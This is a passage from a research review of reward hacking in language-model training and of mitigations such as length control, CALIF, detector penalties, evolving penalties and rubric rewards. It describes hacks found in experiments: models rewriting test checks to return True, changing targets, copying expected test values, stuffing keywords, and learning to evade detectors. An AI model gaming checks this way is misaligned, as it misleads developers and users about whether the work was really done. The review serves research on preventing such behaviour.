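For AlpacaEval, Wang and Xiong emphasise a length-controlled win rate, because the judge is known to favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much. A version of GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when they prompted it for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they prompted it to be concise. Their correction first fits a model of the judge's preferences:

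P(win on prompt x) = logistic(a + b × tanh(Δ/σ) + c × γ_x)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The term a stands for the difference in quality between the model and its opponent, and Δ for the difference in length between their two responses, with standard deviation σ. The coefficient b measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function flattens the effect of very large differences. γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and c allows the two models to respond differently to difficulty. The second step removes the length term and averages the result over all prompts:

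length-controlled win rate = 100 × mean of logistic(a + c × γ_x)

The result estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's. In the example above, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

AutoRule had the highest length-controlled win rates. In the table below, ordinary win rates are in brackets.

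| Training | UltraFeedback, against SFT | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 7.09 | 15.2% (11.1%) | 66.3% (67.0%) |
| GRPO | 75.9% | 7.68 | 15.1% (16.1%) | 72.7% (82.2%) |
| GRPO, length control | 75.9% | 7.40 | 16.8% (16.8%) | 66.1% (80.2%) |
| GRPO, length penalty | 76.1% | 7.29 | 16.2% (12.5%) | 71.0% (76.6%) |
| AutoRule | 77.2% | 7.85 | 21.6% (18.6%) | 77.0% (83.3%) |

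AutoRule's headline result, a 28.6% relative improvement on AlpacaEval, is its 4.8-point lead over the best baseline in the fourth column. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations graded out of 10. For this test, Wang and Xiong extracted a separate set of rules from half of the questions and tested on the other half, so the test questions were new but came from the same source as the rules. AutoRule scored higher than plain GRPO on the second turn (7.83 against 7.38) and slightly lower on the first (7.88 against 7.98).

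AutoRule leads plain GRPO by 1.3 points on UltraFeedback (in-distribution) and 1.1 points on AlpacaEval (OOD) in ordinary win rate against the SFT model, so it retains about 85% of its lead OOD. This fraction is very uncertain because both leads are small enough that chance could account for them. The AlpacaEval lead is 4.3 points when the win rate is length-controlled, but the benefit appears to grow OOD only because that figure uses a different metric from the UltraFeedback one.

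A higher win rate also doesn't show that a model hacks less. Wang and Xiong tested for hacking directly by training for two passes over the data and checking whether the win rate declined, the sign of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had described. They evaluated a checkpoint every two steps, on 128 prompts per test. After step 52, the UltraFeedback win rate fell for plain GRPO and GRPO with the length penalty, but held steady for AutoRule and GRPO with length control. In-distribution, a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty therefore prevented the decline as well as the rules did.

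On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished the second pass about 5 points ahead of every GRPO baseline. This lead is better evidence for the rules, since length control did not match it. However, AutoRule already led the best baseline by 4.8 points after one pass. If the rules had mainly prevented a decline seen in the baselines, the lead should have grown during the second pass. The nearly constant lead suggests that AutoRule's model was better on this measure from early on, which is a different benefit from protection against hacking.

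### How much of the gain is brevity

Wang and Xiong also trained versions of AutoRule with parts removed. The table shows these versions' win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, along with two baselines.

| Version | Length-controlled | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoRule | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| No conciseness instruction | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| No conciseness instruction, no scaling | 14.5% | 17.8% |
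| Best baseline (GRPO, length control) | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 15.1% | 16.1% |

In the June 2025 version, the original table has the headings for the two opponents swapped, as the main results show. The text also describes one run as having no scaling, while the table labels it as having no conciseness instruction. The table's label is probably right, because the list of training times uses the same labels and a model not told to be concise would probably gain on the ordinary win rate and lose on the length-controlled one.

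On that reading, the conciseness instruction accounts for most of the OOD gain. Full AutoRule beats plain GRPO by 6.5 points. Without the instruction, it beats plain GRPO by only 1.4 points and has no advantage over the best baseline. The exact wording of the rules seems to matter less. When Wang and Xiong extracted the rules from R1's final explanations instead of its reasoning, the length-controlled win rate fell by only 1.9 points.

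The ordinary win rate, by contrast, was 3 points higher without the conciseness instruction than with it, so the judge preferred those responses before the correction for length. Many of the rules call for more content, such as examples, numbered steps and practical advice, and a model that follows them will tend to write more. The length correction then removes most of the credit for the extra text.

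Still, the metric doesn't simply reward short answers. Dubois and colleagues found that prompting for concise answers lowered the length-controlled win rate of all six models they tested, by between 0.7 and 8.6 points against each model's ordinary responses. Length correction raised the length-penalty baseline's win rate by 3.7 points and AutoRule's by 3.0, which suggests that both models wrote noticeably shorter responses than GPT-4. Yet AutoRule ended up 5.4 points higher than the baseline. Shortness alone therefore doesn't produce the gain, and the combination of rules and conciseness may contribute, perhaps by teaching the model to cover the same points in fewer words.

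The correction is less certain for models with short responses, because it estimates how well they would do with longer responses that they never wrote. In a deliberate attack on the metric, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's outputs to a few characters and left intact those that compared well with the opponent's. This raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a safeguard in the final version reduced it only to 12.2%. AutoRule did not do this, but the example shows that the score can be too high for a model that writes short responses to the prompts it handles poorly.

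Repeating the training with a verifier that checks only for conciseness would resolve much of this uncertainty. If that run also reached about 21%, the rules would be unnecessary on this test. Until then, AutoRule is evidence that rules combined with a demand for conciseness improve one OOD score, but only weak evidence that rules protect against hacking. Wang and Xiong say that AutoRule still needs testing on a broader range of tasks and domains, and that they have no formal theory of how such rules reduce hacking. The method is also slow because the verifier must answer 25 questions about every response. One pass took 15 hours, compared with 4 for plain GRPO on the same hardware.

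### Rules that a program checks

Programs are a cleaner test of the second premise because a program that counts words or looks for a keyword almost never misapplies its rule. If models mainly exploited errors of judgement, such rewards should be nearly immune to hacking.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on requests with added constraints that a short program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. They also built IFBench, a test with 58 types of constraint that don't appear in training. Training raised the IFBench score of a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 from 25.5 to 44.6, so the skill of satisfying constraints carried over to new ones. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop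 should cut its prices to maximise profit, and added several constraints on keywords, length and formatting. The model didn't answer the question and instead repeatedly wrote the required keywords in bold.

The program applied its rules correctly in such cases, but the hack was possible because no rule covered the actual question. The second premise therefore does not account for loopholes that come from what a rule leaves out, since easier judgements only reduce errors in applying the rule. Narrowing a rule until a program can check it may even create more of these loopholes.

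Two early mitigations added another grader so that the reward again depended on how well the response answered the question. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a bonus to responses that satisfied constraints and also scored well with a general reward model, and a deduction to those that scored badly. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose back to 31.6, recovering 84% of the loss. However, IFBench reached only 30, so the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on new constraints. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check whether a response fulfilled the intent of the instruction, and rewarded the response only if it passed this check and all the others. It measured hacking with trap instructions, which were kept out of the reward. One type asks for a title in double angle brackets and gives a placeholder as an example, which a hacking model copies. The intent check cut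 the share of trap instructions that the model hacked from 14.53% to 7.60%. The traps detect only hacks on a predefined list, so the true rates may be higher.

The problem also shows up in leading models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three strong language models grade, from 1 to 10, how well IFBench responses answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request for an explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the program's check but scored 2.00.

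Yoon and colleagues then compared published checkpoints of the OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's training also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't show that the constraint checker was the cause. They therefore trained models using only the checker's reward, and found the same pattern in all five set-ups. One model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered with the single word "config".

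### Adding the request back without another grader

Yoon and colleagues' correction, CALIF, starts from a formula for the probability of a response y given a request x and a constraint c. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor is the probability that the response satisfies the constraint, which the program checks. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. The checker's reward omits this second factor, so it doesn't penalize a response for being unrelated to the request.

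Rewarding the second factor directly, the obvious remedy, produced a new hack. The reward used the probabilities that the model assigned before reinforcement learning, and the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write repetitive text because it is very predictable. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF instead rewards a limited range of probabilities. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to a response when it sees only the request. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. These two answers have values ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, and ℓ₀ is normally the lower. If v is the checker's reward, the new reward is

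- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

A response that satisfies the constraint but neglects the request usually falls below ℓ₀ and earns no bonus. Repetitive text tends to rise above ℓ₁ and earns nothing. Removing the lower limit, ℓ₀, reduced Qwen3-1.7B's response quality to 2.16, the same as with the checker alone, and removing the upper limit, ℓ₁, reduced it to 3.51.

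Even a bonus of 0.1 can affect training substantially. When every response in a group satisfies the constraint, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales that difference up to full-sized advantages. This probably explains why CALIF also preserved quality with a bonus of just 0.001.

The next table gives averages of the published results for the five set-ups, which used models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. ComplexBench is a separate benchmark that grades responses against rubrics. Its utility score covers whether answers are useful and factual.

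| | Before training | Checker only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, IFBench | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Response quality (1–10), IFBench | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Utility, ComplexBench | 57.7% | 51.4% | 57.6% |

The utility row bears on the third premise. ComplexBench uses different instructions and a different grader, and an empty answer earns no credit for usefulness, but the models trained on the checker alone still did worse than before training. Across three rubric-based benchmarks, they beat their starting models in only 14 of 45 comparisons, and 9 of the 14 came from the two set-ups in which the model reasons before answering. Some of the decline could be a general loss of ability rather than a habit of neglecting the request. On IFBench, though, quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts whose constraints the model had already satisfied before training, and Qwen3-1.7B's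 average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Those results fit well with a habit of skimping on the answer. If that is the cause, a shortcut learned from rules can carry over to new settings just like one learned from a reward model.

CALIF's protection also generalized. It removed about 98% of the loss in utility on ComplexBench and beat the starting models in 40 of the 45 comparisons. In three of the other five, its utility score was lower by less than a point, so CALIF mainly preserved the usefulness of answers rather than improving it.

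The models trained with CALIF kept only 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction, so they may have lost less response quality simply because they learned less. Yoon and colleagues tested this by strengthening the KL penalty in ordinary training until Qwen3-1.7B's response quality was back at its starting level of 3.98. Constraint satisfaction was then 23.0%, barely above the initial 22.2%. CALIF reached 28.8% with a response quality of 4.01, so slower learning alone does not explain its protection. Part of the gain it gave up was also worthless to users. When training on the checker alone turned a failed constraint into a passed one, response quality fell by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 under CALIF.

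Yoon and colleagues also tried a language-model judge as the source of the bonus, with the same grading prompt they used to measure response quality. For Tülu 3, training with a strong judge raised the score on that prompt but lowered a score that used different criteria. Response quality was 5.43, compared with 5.23 under CALIF. But on FollowBench, a rubric-based benchmark, the share of responses that met every requirement fell from 65.3% before training to 63.3%, while CALIF raised it to 67.9%.

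CALIF sets both limits of its range from the starting model's own answers. If that model answers a request badly, those answers still define the range, and a much better answer may fall outside it and lose the bonus or the whole reward.

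## Penalties for specific hacks

A penalty for a specific hack needs a detector that recognises it. In the simplest case,

new reward = old reward − λ × d

where d is 1 if the detector flags the response and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The developer doesn't have to define a good response, only to recognise one kind of bad one. The drawback may be narrowness, since the model may learn to avoid only that one hack and not hacking in general. Telling the two apart takes a test with a different loophole and a measure of hacking that played no part in training.

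### When the penalty's detector also measures the result

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalised two hacks on medical exam questions. Their prompt told the model to reason inside one pair of tags and then give the letter of its answer inside another. In the first hack, the model simply states the answer in the reasoning block, without any reasoning. In the second, it writes its reasoning before the block. The total reward is

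R = 1.0 × R_binary − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structural

R_binary is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, which is what a successful hack of the second kind produces.

P_answer uses an embedding model to compare the whole reasoning block with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. P_structural is a fixed penalty that applies when too many words come before the reasoning block.

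Tarek and Beheshti trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. They tested the models on 200 in-distribution questions from MedQA and 200 out-of-distribution (OOD) questions from the health part of MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge benchmark. The table shows hacking rates among all responses.

| | MedQA | MMLU-Pro Health |
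|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Llama, before training | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 0.06 | 0.36 |

For Qwen, the protective effect was 18 percentage points in-distribution and 25 points OOD, so the protection carried over in full. For Llama, it was 5 points in-distribution and −4 points OOD, though the OOD difference was only eight responses. Llama's OOD accuracy also fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Tarek and Beheshti suspect that the health questions required knowledge the model lacked.

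Even the Qwen result is hard to interpret as a reduction in hacking. Qwen broke the format in 60% of its responses before training had offered it any reward to exploit. Its accuracy then was 10% on questions with four options, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its responses probably contained no readable answer. Much of the measured hacking is therefore a small model's failure to follow instructions. A separate check of the detectors' thresholds supports this, since without the penalties at most 1% of responses leaked the answer early, while 13% had too much text before the reasoning block.

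The more general problem is that the same two detectors determine both the penalties and the hacking rate. A fall in the rate shows that the model learned to produce responses that the detectors don't flag, but not whether it uses other hacks. A model could pad the reasoning block with filler until the block as a whole no longer resembled a leaked answer, or move its surplus text to the end of the response. Either trick could bring both the penalty and the measured hacking rate to zero.

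Tarek and Beheshti ran two checks that don't depend on the detectors. In the first, 15 people without clinical training compared responses from the penalised Llama model and the untrained one, preferring the penalised model in 74 of 150 judgements and the untrained one in 25. This comparison leaves out the run without penalties, so it can't isolate their effect. It also contradicts the metric, which showed less hacking by the untrained model on MedQA (0.03 against 0.06). In the second check, GPT-4o and a medical language model scored responses for reward hacking, and their scores for the penalised model had a correlation of zero.

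Training can also make a detector less accurate. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, found that a model can learn to write hacks that a purely text-based detector misses. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared two ways of using a detector. Adjusting the reward with the detector's score kept hacking near zero in all three seeds. Adding the score directly to the training loss worked less well, and by step 720 every detector used this way failed to flag known hacks at its original threshold. This happened even in runs where hacking had stayed low, so the detectors were no longer useful for measuring hacking.

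### A penalty tested against a different hack

Countdown-Code provides a better test, because the penalty targets a different hack from the one in the OOD evaluation. Khalifa and colleagues first taught models to hack. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the visible test. Of these, 1.2% (fewer than 200) were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. They then trained the models on these examples with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems.

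Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, but after this SFT stage it ended up hacking in 96% of its responses. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero after training on the same examples. In another experiment, on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the SFT set at 2,000 examples and set the share of hacks to 5%, 10% or 20%. The models began hacking sooner when the share was larger. Hacking in Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at 45–52% with the larger shares, whereas Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with all three shares.

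The SFT examples also shaped how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always replaced the checking function with one that returns True. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without any SFT, always changed the target number instead of the test. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

On HumanEval, the models copied the expected values from the visible tests. For one function, the visible tests expected 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], and Qwen3-8B wrote a program that returned those values for those lists and 0 for everything else. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 0.03 before any fine-tuning to 0.38 after SFT and reinforcement learning.

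Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty p of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The reward became

- 1, if the test passes and the solution is correct
- 1 − p, if the test passes and the solution is wrong
- 0, if the test fails

Comparing the files catches every hack in this environment. All three penalties brought hacking on Countdown-Code below 20%. Out-of-distribution hacking rates also fell as the penalty grew. With the largest penalty, the rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

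The share of training-induced hacking that the penalty removed on HumanEval, taking the rate before any fine-tuning as the baseline, is

S = (0.38 − 0.15) / (0.38 − 0.03) = 0.23 / 0.35 ≈ 66%

or about two thirds. On LeetCode it is at least 79%, and higher if the model hacked at all before training.

These figures avoid the circularity of the medical results because the penalty responded to edited files, while a separate language model measured the OOD rates by checking for copied test values and similar shortcuts. On outputs from the unpenalised Qwen2.5-7B, that model's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.63 on HumanEval and 0.80 on LeetCode (1 is perfect), so the LeetCode labels are more reliable.

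Greater coding ability is also unlikely to explain the lower hack rate. The rate counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would fall if the penalised model wrote more honest solutions and the same number of hacks. But for the rate on HumanEval to fall from 0.38 to 0.15 this way, the number of honest solutions per hack would have to rise from about 1.6 to 5.7, which means writing about 3.5 times as many honest solutions.

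The penalty therefore reduced a hack that it never targeted, but the model may not have learned a general rule against hacking. In Qwen3-8B, the HumanEval hack rate was only 0.03 after SFT and rose to 0.17 during reinforcement learning, which suggests that earning reward for hacks in training led the model to hack on HumanEval too. A penalty that makes hacks rare in training would prevent this spread without teaching the model to avoid hacks it had already learned elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked on HumanEval to begin with, so the experiment could show little reduction below the starting level. A stronger test would start with a model that already copies test values, penalise it for editing files, and check whether the copying declines too.

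Countdown-Code is also an unusually favourable case because its detector misses nothing, so the penalised reward would equal the true reward at p = 1. Detection is rarely this complete in real environments.

### How large a penalty has to be

In Countdown-Code, a detected hack still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, more than an honest failure. GRPO's advantage formula shows when such a mild penalty can work. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem. If four are hacks and four are honest failures, then without a penalty the rewards are 1 and 0, ignoring the separate formatting reward, and each hack has an advantage of +1. With a penalty of p = 0.75, the rewards are 0.25 and 0, but the standard deviation shrinks in proportion, so the advantage is still +1. So a penalty below 1 makes no difference on a problem that the model never solves honestly.

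An honest solution in the group changes the result. The next table shows the advantages for a group of two honest solutions, four hacks and two honest failures.

| | No penalty | p = 0.25 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.67 |
| Hack | +0.58 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Honest failure | −1.73 | −1.67 | −1.00 |

The small penalty still makes hacking more likely, but by less than before, while the large one makes it less likely. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking better. It also means that a mild penalty depends on the model's ability to do the task in order to work.

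Jiang and colleagues tested penalties in a harder setting. They trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts, and subtracted λ times the score of a detector that reads the model's internal activations from the reward. A separate language model labelled the hacks, so the detector was not used to measure the effect of its own penalty. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions on held-out problems were hacks. The figure was 81% with λ = 0.5 and 30% with λ = 1. It fell to 1–5% with λ = 2 or 10, which made a confidently detected hack score below an honest failure. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

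The experiments with the two weakest penalties used training data in which some of the visible tests contradicted the problem, so only a shortcut could pass them. By the calculation above, a penalty below 1 should have no effect on those problems. The outcome also depended on the detector and the length of training. Another detector with λ = 0.5 reduced the share to 53%, and the activation-based detector with λ = 1 reduced it to zero after more than twice as many steps.

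### Other mitigations in the same environment

Khalifa and colleagues compared the penalty with other ways of stopping Qwen2.5-7B from hacking. They tried clean data, removing every hack from the SFT set before running the same reinforcement learning. They also tried two prompt warnings during reinforcement learning. The milder one was to leave the test unmodified and concentrate on legitimate arithmetic, and the stricter one added that any trick to bypass the checks would invalidate the solution. With inoculation prompting, the training prompt instead included an explanation of how to use the loophole.

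All of these methods brought hacking on Countdown-Code below 20%, but they differed greatly in their effect on the true reward, the share of problems the model really solved.

| Mitigation | True reward | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT data | about 0.78, the highest | an exact check of each example, once |
| Penalty | recovered and kept rising | a detector run on every response |
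| Mild warning | settled near 0.40 | knowledge of the loophole |
| Strict warning | fell to zero | knowledge of the loophole |
| Inoculation prompting | fell early, then partly recovered | knowledge of the loophole |

With the strict warning, the model stopped hacking but also stopped solving problems. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have missed the second effect and ranked the strict warning among the best methods, especially since the warnings reduced hacking faster than the penalties did.

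With inoculation prompting, models hacked in nearly all their responses during training but almost never after the instruction was removed, so the habit had become tied to the prompt. The frequent hacking during training may explain the lower true reward, since a model that earns its reward by rewriting the test gets little practice in arithmetic. Other studies of inoculation have used very different settings.

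Clean data did best on both measures and prevented models from learning to hack, but it would not have helped the two models that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where an exact check is practical and a penalty where it isn't. Only the penalty has OOD results, so the ranking in the table applies only to the training environment.

### Hacks that replace the penalised one

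The penalty in Countdown-Code covered every hack available in training, so the model had no other hack to switch to. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested what happens when alternatives exist, using language-model judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". In each of two runs, one such pattern took over. The researchers then repeated each run with a rule that rejected that pattern. Another pattern took over both times, only 10 steps later than the original in one case and 20 in the other.

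The result shows that blocking one loophole can barely improve the true reward. But the researchers had deliberately added 14 patterns to the SFT data, making up about a quarter of the examples, so the model had many substitutes for the blocked loophole. Without this training, the same model produced such patterns far too rarely for any of them to take over within 300 steps. A narrow penalty is therefore most likely to fail when the model already produces several hacks that the grader accepts.

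A detector that recognised hacking in general would remove the need to name each hack, but current detectors are only partly general. When Jiang and colleagues left hacks hidden in the solution code out of their detector's training data, it still ranked them above honest responses 99% of the time. When they left out hacks that tampered with tests, the figure was only 76–82% (guessing would give 50%). On a different set of programming problems, one version of the detector scored 92% and another 63%.

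### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, take a different approach to narrowness and have a language model write new penalties as training proceeds. Their method, Dynalize, starts from a reward model trained on human preferences and uses the reward

r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the response triggers)

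Every five training steps, the large model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their reward-model scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those. It can propose a penalty, such as one for asking several questions at once, if it finds evidence for it in responses to at least two prompts. A second check discards proposals that duplicate an active penalty. A smaller model then judges every response against the active penalties, and a penalty lapses when no response in a training step triggers it.

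Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. The reward model for counselling was based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They used external benchmarks to estimate true quality. In MindEval, a language model plays 50 patients in ten-turn conversations, and a judge rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

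| | MindEval, peak | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, peak | EQ-Bench, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the training score kept rising while both benchmark scores peaked and then declined, again showing overoptimisation. The penalties reduced the fall from the peak by about 60% on both tasks (from 0.32 to 0.12 and from 4.1 to 1.6). They also raised the peaks, which a developer could not achieve by stopping the run without penalties at the right moment. Part of the benefit may not come from preventing hacking, because the penalties also add the judgement of GLM 5.2 to a reward that otherwise depends on a weaker model.

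GLM 5.2 was also the judge on both benchmarks, which creates a milder form of the circularity problem. For MindEval, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the advantage was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as judge and 0.46 and 0.64 with the others, so the result doesn't depend on that judge. They didn't run this check for the creative-writing result.

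One of MindEval's five criteria is whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing, which many of the penalties target. The penalties raised this score by 1.14 points, which accounts for about half of the overall gain. Three of the researchers also helped create MindEval. The other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, still improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, or 0.29 on average.

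The training records give some direct evidence that penalties for specific hacks do not teach a model to avoid hacking in general. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With evolving penalties, it grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that habit. GLM 5.2 introduced that penalty, which targeted conversational filler and listed "Okay, so" as an example, at step 47. It had already introduced five penalties for other habits, but these did not visibly slow the growth of this one. GLM 5.2 also kept finding new flaws until step 187, though a model asked for flaws every five steps may find some in any set of responses.

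Retraining the reward model didn't end the hacking either. Baldo and colleagues trained a new one on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that favoured responses free of the penalised habits. When they optimised against it, MindEval scores rose and then fell, as before. They describe the hacks in the new run as mostly different, although several, including stacked questions, closely resemble the old ones. One new penalty targeted replies of a word or two, such as "Night." Many of the earlier penalties had targeted padding, so the added comparisons may have pushed the reward model too far towards brevity.

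Even if each new hack is penalized, the model may also keep finding others. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models to score well under simulated regulations and prohibited each loophole the models exploited. In an extended test, the models kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds, and some later strategies used the old mechanism with new wording that satisfied the prohibition. Making the penalties in the scoring up to 20 times larger mostly delayed the first loophole. The reward gave extra credit for beating the best score so far, so the models probably had a stronger incentive to search for loopholes than in ordinary training.

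Evolving penalties therefore partly address the objection that fixed penalties are too narrow. They can reach hacks that nobody listed beforehand, but only once a hack is common enough to appear in a small sample, and each penalty seems to suppress little beyond its own target. Baldo and colleagues compared their method only with using the reward model alone. A new run that applied the final list of penalties from the first step would show how much of the benefit comes from updating the list rather than from having one. They tested the counselling model only on counselling and the story-writing model only on stories, so the results cover new prompts and new graders but not new kinds of task.

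## Better graders and rubrics that vary during training

Developers can make hacks earn less reward by changing the grader or its criteria instead of adding penalties. Much recent work concerns rubric rewards, which developers use for open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

### Why a fixed rubric is easy to exploit

A rubric is a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for grading one prompt's response. A language model, the training judge, decides whether the response meets each of the K criteria (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

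R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Medical rubrics in RubricHub, a dataset of prompts with rubrics, average about 30 criteria. One prompt asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria include giving the peak age as 2 to 3 years, answering briefly and using the exact phrase "ligament laxity". *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that rubrics give factual correctness more weight than style and include negative criteria for common or dangerous errors.

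Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric gives the model a stable target. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A model can satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content, and every training step then reinforces the habit. In their main runs, the model trains on each prompt only about 1.3 times on average, so it rarely gets the same rubric twice. The stable part of the target must therefore be mostly the criteria that different prompts share.

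### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can earn undeserved reward because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the responses with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges. On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

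Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Under the weak judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter model, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

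The share of new credits that are mistakes could rise without the model getting better at exploiting the judge, because real improvements become rarer late in training while the judge keeps making mistakes. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, gives firmer evidence and is also an OOD test. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to it.

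The amount of exploitation that remains under the strong judge is less certain. On a separate set of medical responses that human experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2 on a 100-point agreement measure, against 79.7 to 80.9). So when the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, the panel may be wrong.

The most common error was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the response satisfied only one, which accounted for 33% of about 53,000 errors. In another 21%, the judges checked only that the response was on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might therefore remove many errors even without a better judge.

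To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

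The judges without the rubric, however, had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. Responses had become 2.8 times as long during training, so these instructions favoured the starting model. The size of the preference depends partly on the prompt, but a loss of factual correctness in medical answers matters under any reasonable standard.

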